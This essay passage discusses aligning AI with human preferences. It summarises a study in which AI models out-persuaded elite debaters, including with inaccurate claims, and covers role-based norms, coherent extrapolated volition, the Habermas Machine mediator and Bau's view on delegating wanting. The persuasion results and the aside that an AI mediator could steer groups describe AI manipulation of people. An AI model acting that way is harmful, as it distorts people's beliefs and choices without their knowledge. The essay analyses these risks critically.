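*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested how much AI can influence people in one conversation. Across four experiments, 6,923 people had 18,978 text conversations with AI models, human persuaders, or an AI that discussed something neutral. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after talking for a median of 14 minutes. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a person.

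The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of preparation, and could win up to £1,000 for being persuasive. For a second experiment, 43 of them practised against the AI and studied what it would have said in their earlier conversations. The table shows how far each group shifted people's views compared with the neutral conversation, and how much further the AI models shifted them.

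| Human persuaders | Shift in points | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Of people who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% across the groups of human persuaders.

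The AI models wrote 294 words per message, while the debaters wrote 54 and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers made the models' messages about as short and slow as the debaters', the models lost their lead over the coached debaters and made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and people mostly could not tell them apart.

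In the last experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the neutral conversation, an AI model raised donations by about 21 pence per person, and professional fundraisers raised them by about 7 pence.

Most of the effect on attitudes faded. When 2,782 people rated the policies again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers could no longer detect any effect on donations after about four and a half months.

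These experiments measured opinions about policies, which people can change without changing what they want. Someone who starts supporting a bus subsidy because she learns that it cuts pollution may have wanted clean air all along. The models also had instructions to persuade, unlike Dora's feed. But an AI that ran public services could talk to people every week, and nobody has tested whether the effects would build up. If it explained the options to citizens and then asked what they wanted, its explanation would influence some of their answers. In the survey about AI behaviour, 18% of people said they didn't want AI to influence their opinions or to be biased.

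### Norms for each role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also object that preferences aren't the most basic thing people care about. People form preferences from values and reasons. If Dora prefers rye because she thinks it's healthier, she may switch when she learns that it isn't, and a planner that had recorded only her ranking wouldn't predict the change. Some options can't be ranked, such as two careers that are good in very different ways. People also adapt to what they can get, so residents of a district that has never had a clinic may not ask for one.

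Preferences can also be a poor guide to what is fair. Most users might enjoy an AI that wrote copyrighted stories for them, but a majority vote would not account for the copyright holders' claims. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that they could have a veto.

They argue that preference training already aims at something other than preferences. Raters usually judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, rather than saying what they want for themselves. Their choices are therefore evidence of how well an answer meets a standard, and that evidence can be wrong. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked 50 conversations from the group that had often asked for truthfulness, and found two in which the user had chosen the answer with the most mistakes.

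Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that each AI system follow norms for its role, negotiated by the people it affects. A self-driving car would follow the rules of the road. A good personal assistant would admit when it didn't know what someone wanted, explain a hard choice without making it for them, and refuse to harm others. In a city's bread supply, an ordering system might have to report its stocks honestly, and a delivery system might have to serve every district. Within such limits, each system could pursue its own users' goals.

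This would produce many AI systems with different jobs instead of one planner. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think a single AI that maximised humanity's combined preferences would have too much to calculate, partly for the reasons Mises and Hayek gave against central planning. AI could weaken that objection by collecting and copying local knowledge. Their political objection is harder to answer. Every organisation able to build such a planner has investors or a government to satisfy, so it has little reason to build one that serves everyone equally.

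A system that follows norms would still have to learn how they apply in unforeseen cases, whom its actions affect, and what its users want. A preference theorist could reply that people rank norms too, and that their rankings can form the same cycle as Ana's, Ben's and Carla's. If people can't agree on norms, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest using ones they would hypothetically accept, but predicting those requires much the same knowledge of what people want. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues do make a good case that people can agree on a few standards more easily than on a ranking of every possible outcome. The three council members might all accept taking turns to choose how the city uses its empty buildings. But norms about honesty and fair delivery don't determine how many loaves to bake, so a planner would still need to know how much bread people want.

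*Positive Alignment* (2026) takes up the idea of norms for each role and adds that the public should discuss which abilities AI ought to develop in its users. It still treats preferences as useful information.

### What people would want if they knew more

Twenty years earlier, Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) made the much more ambitious proposal to base an AI's goal on what people would want under better conditions. The LessWrong Wiki article of the same name gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and chooses box A, though the diamond is in box B. Someone who knows this helps him more by handing him box B.

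The full proposal applies this to all of humanity. According to LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to their own ideals and had spent longer growing up together. It would then look for the wants on which these people agreed. In a mailing-list message, Yudkowsky added that humanity's collective will would also decide how the AI worked, and might replace it with something else.

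Such an AI would have to learn far more than what people want now. Fred's case is easy because he has one clear goal and one false belief. To predict what Ruth would want if she were more like the person she wishes she were, the AI would have to know which of her wishes about herself to trust. What she ended up wanting might also depend on what she learned first. And if the improved versions of Ana, Ben and Carla still disagreed about the building, the proposal wouldn't settle what the city should do with it.

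Preference theorists can accept most of Yudkowsky's proposal, since it still aims at what people want and only corrects their ignorance and mistakes. Carroll and colleagues class it with the rules that select one reward function as correct, so somebody has to decide what counts as an improvement. Someone who disliked the result might be told that a wiser version of herself had approved it, whereas under Zhi-Xuan's approach people could at least object to a norm during the negotiations.

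### Letting AI help people agree

AI could also help people work out an agreement themselves. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind published tests of a system called the "Habermas Machine". Members of a small group each wrote an opinion on a political question. A language model drafted several statements for the group, a second model predicted how each member would rank them, and a voting rule picked the winner. The members then criticised the winning statement, and the system revised it. More than 5,000 people in Britain took part. They preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards.

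In another trial, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to suggest and vote on rules for a chatbot, then trained a model to follow the resulting rules. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale looked for other public efforts to write such rules and found none that included people outside the United States. Neither trial gave participants control of a budget or a law, so the participants had less to lose by compromising than the council does.

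The Habermas Machine still has to learn people's preferences, because it predicts how they will rank its statements. Someone who thinks AI should target preferences could therefore cite its success as support, as long as the preferences are those people form after hearing one another. Arrow's theorem still applies to the voting rule, though a newly written statement may offer a compromise that wasn't among the original options. A mediator like this could steer the group by choosing which compromises to draft. Given how persuasive AI can be, it would be worth checking whether groups reach different conclusions with different mediators.

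### Whether people can delegate wanting

In *The Art of Wanting* (2026), the computer scientist David Bau argues that people shouldn't hand AI the job of wanting at all. He divides that job into understanding what a choice would lead to, specifying that choice, and recognising whether the result is what you had in mind. A four-year-old who eats a whole bag of sweets fails at the first, because he wants the taste and doesn't foresee the stomach ache. AI can help by predicting consequences, but Bau says people have to understand those predictions themselves.

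Bau's main argument is that AI may become extremely good at predicting what people want but has no standing to decide for them, because people and their children live with the consequences. He compares AI to a houseplant, which nobody consults about urban planning even though it reliably grows towards the sun.

Andy Jones, who works at Anthropic, replied that he too might be like a plant growing towards the sun. He doubted that everyone has the rich inner process of wanting that Bau seemed to describe, and suspected that something simpler could produce the same behaviour. Bau answered that his argument depends on what people have to lose, not on any special inner experience. Another commenter objected that developers could give an AI agent something to lose by connecting it to a bank account. But Mona's café had a budget, and nobody would say this entitled Mona to decide whether office workers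 should have lunch.

A preference theorist can agree with Bau about authority, because Russell would have a machine work out what people want without giving it a right to choose for them. Bau's position also requires AI to learn a lot about people, including which consequences they would care about and how to explain those consequences.

The two sides disagree more about how much people should decide for themselves. Nobody in a city could understand and specify every bread delivery. Bau found that AI let him manage software about twenty times as complex for the same effort, but that he could no longer understand or specify everything in advance, so he had to notice what went wrong and try again. Citizens could do the same with a bread supply if they could see what reached the shops and had the power to change the plan.
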